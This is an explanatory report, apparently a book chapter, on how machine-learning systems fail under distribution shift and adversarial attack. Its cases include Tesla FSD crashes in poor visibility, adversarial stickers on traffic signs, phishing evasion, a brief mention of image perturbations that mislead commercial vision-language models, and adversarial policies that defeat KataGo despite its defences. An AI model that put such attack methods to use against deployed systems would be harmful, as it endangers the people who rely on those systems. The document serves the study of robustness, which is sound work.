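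Accuracy can also fall within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 detector on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the set its training images came from and 0.67 on the other, which extended almost a year later. The collection periods overlapped, so time may not be the only reason for the drop.

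### Driving software in fog, dust and glare

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). The software steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered an area with sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

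In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. By then, it had identified nine crashes and planned to examine six more incidents, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The inquiry was still at that stage in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

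Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, so FSD relies only on cameras to see the road. Tesla then added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. It started work on an update to this software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

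NHTSA's explanation of the crashes is still an allegation. In its July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA calls the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver an "alleged defect". In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

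Fog, dust and glare are covariate shifts because they change the camera image without changing what is on the road, but they can also hide a car ahead completely. If the image still contains enough information to detect the car, more training on such images could help. Otherwise, the vehicle needs another sensor or has to slow down and return control to the driver. The published crash summaries don't show whether the images contained enough information.

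The software allegedly fails to recognise poor visibility, and its training data could also explain that. In the July letter, NHTSA asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla had used to train and test two versions of its warning software. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether a condition was rare in training or common but badly learned. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla's public statements were accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

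The nine crashes alone do not give a crash rate, which also depends on the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA also thinks that crashes may have been under-reported because of gaps Tesla described in its data.

Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports Tesla's overall rates as one major collision per 5.1 to 5.7 million miles with FSD engaged, and one per 2.1 million miles when people drive Teslas manually with active safety features. The FSD figures reflect the software and a supervising driver together, and drivers choose when to turn FSD on.

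A system can also have a low overall crash rate despite a serious weakness in fog. Suppose 1% of the distance driven is in fog and the crash rate there is ten times the rate elsewhere. The overall rate is then only 9% higher than it would be without the weakness.

### Altered objects and ordinary attackers

Some failures come from natural conditions such as fog, but an attacker can also design an object to fool the software. The object has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues averaged the attack's gradient over many such conditions and 3D-printed a turtle with the resulting pattern. An ImageNet network classified it as a rifle in 82% of photographs.

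In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A road-sign classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car. People could see the stickers but could still read the sign.

Both experiments tested a classifier on its own, but a complete vehicle also has to find the sign in the scene and combine information over time. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on commercial vehicles. Some attacks worked reliably on one system, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One reason is that many vehicles keep a sign in memory after detecting it once, so an attack meant to hide the sign fails if the vehicle detects it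 even briefly.

Criminals often have easier methods than computing gradients. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese et al., 2022) studied phishing pages that had evaded a commercial machine-learning detector. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks, such as blurring or altering a company's logo. These pages fit Goodfellow's broader definition of adversarial examples, but most of the experiments on small pixel changes don't represent them. The study doesn't rule out gradient attacks, since a successful one may go unnoticed.

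Small changes to images still often mislead current commercial models that accept both images and text, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The rules determine whether a move loses the game, so nobody has to judge whether an altered input should keep its original label. The Go program KataGo plays far better than people, so it is a good test of whether high average ability prevents errors on adversarial inputs.

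KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to explore possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights or gradients. Their program could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

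The attacking program started with random parameters and played against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weaker versions of KataGo, then stronger ones that searched more.

Wang and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo. Its first successful strategy took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The strategy led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

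A new attacker trained against this protected version learned to exploit a different weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. Training the new attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

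This attacker won all 1,048 games when protected KataGo played without search. It still won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% of 50 games against unprotected KataGo at 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. More search lowered the attacker's win rate, but not enough to be a practical defence.

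The attacker beats KataGo but plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who would easily beat those amateurs. The attacker must be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo, since a generally stronger program would also beat the amateurs.

People can exploit the same weakness. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win.

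The attacker also beat programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but such a weak player would normally have almost no chance. Human players have since used the strategy to beat both programs and two others.

### New attacks on defended Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version using 32 visits. But after further training against the defended networks, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the ring attack.

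Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. The first was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, to test whether the network's design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

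| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
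| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It then needs to take one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that move. The network's input includes information about which moves this rule forbids, so missing input does not explain the blunder.

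The defended programs usually stopped attacks they had trained on. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to those earlier attackers. The new ring attacks looked only slightly different to people and were no harder for them to stop. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the network had not learned a general rule for judging such rings, despite seeing many examples.

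The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the defended program's training computation and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The last attacker in the series did better against deeper search, but it used 26% of the defended program's computation. Training on a much larger variety of attacks might make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computation. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results are weak evidence about later programs.

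The transformer also lost, so the weakness does not depend on a convolutional design. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be responsible. Two copies of a program have the same blind spots, so neither gains much by building the positions that would expose them. These positions are then rare in training, as under covariate shift, while the attacker searches for them deliberately, as in an adversarial attack. But a lack of ring positions in training cannot fully explain the weakness, because the defended programs had trained on many of them and still lost to new versions of the attack.
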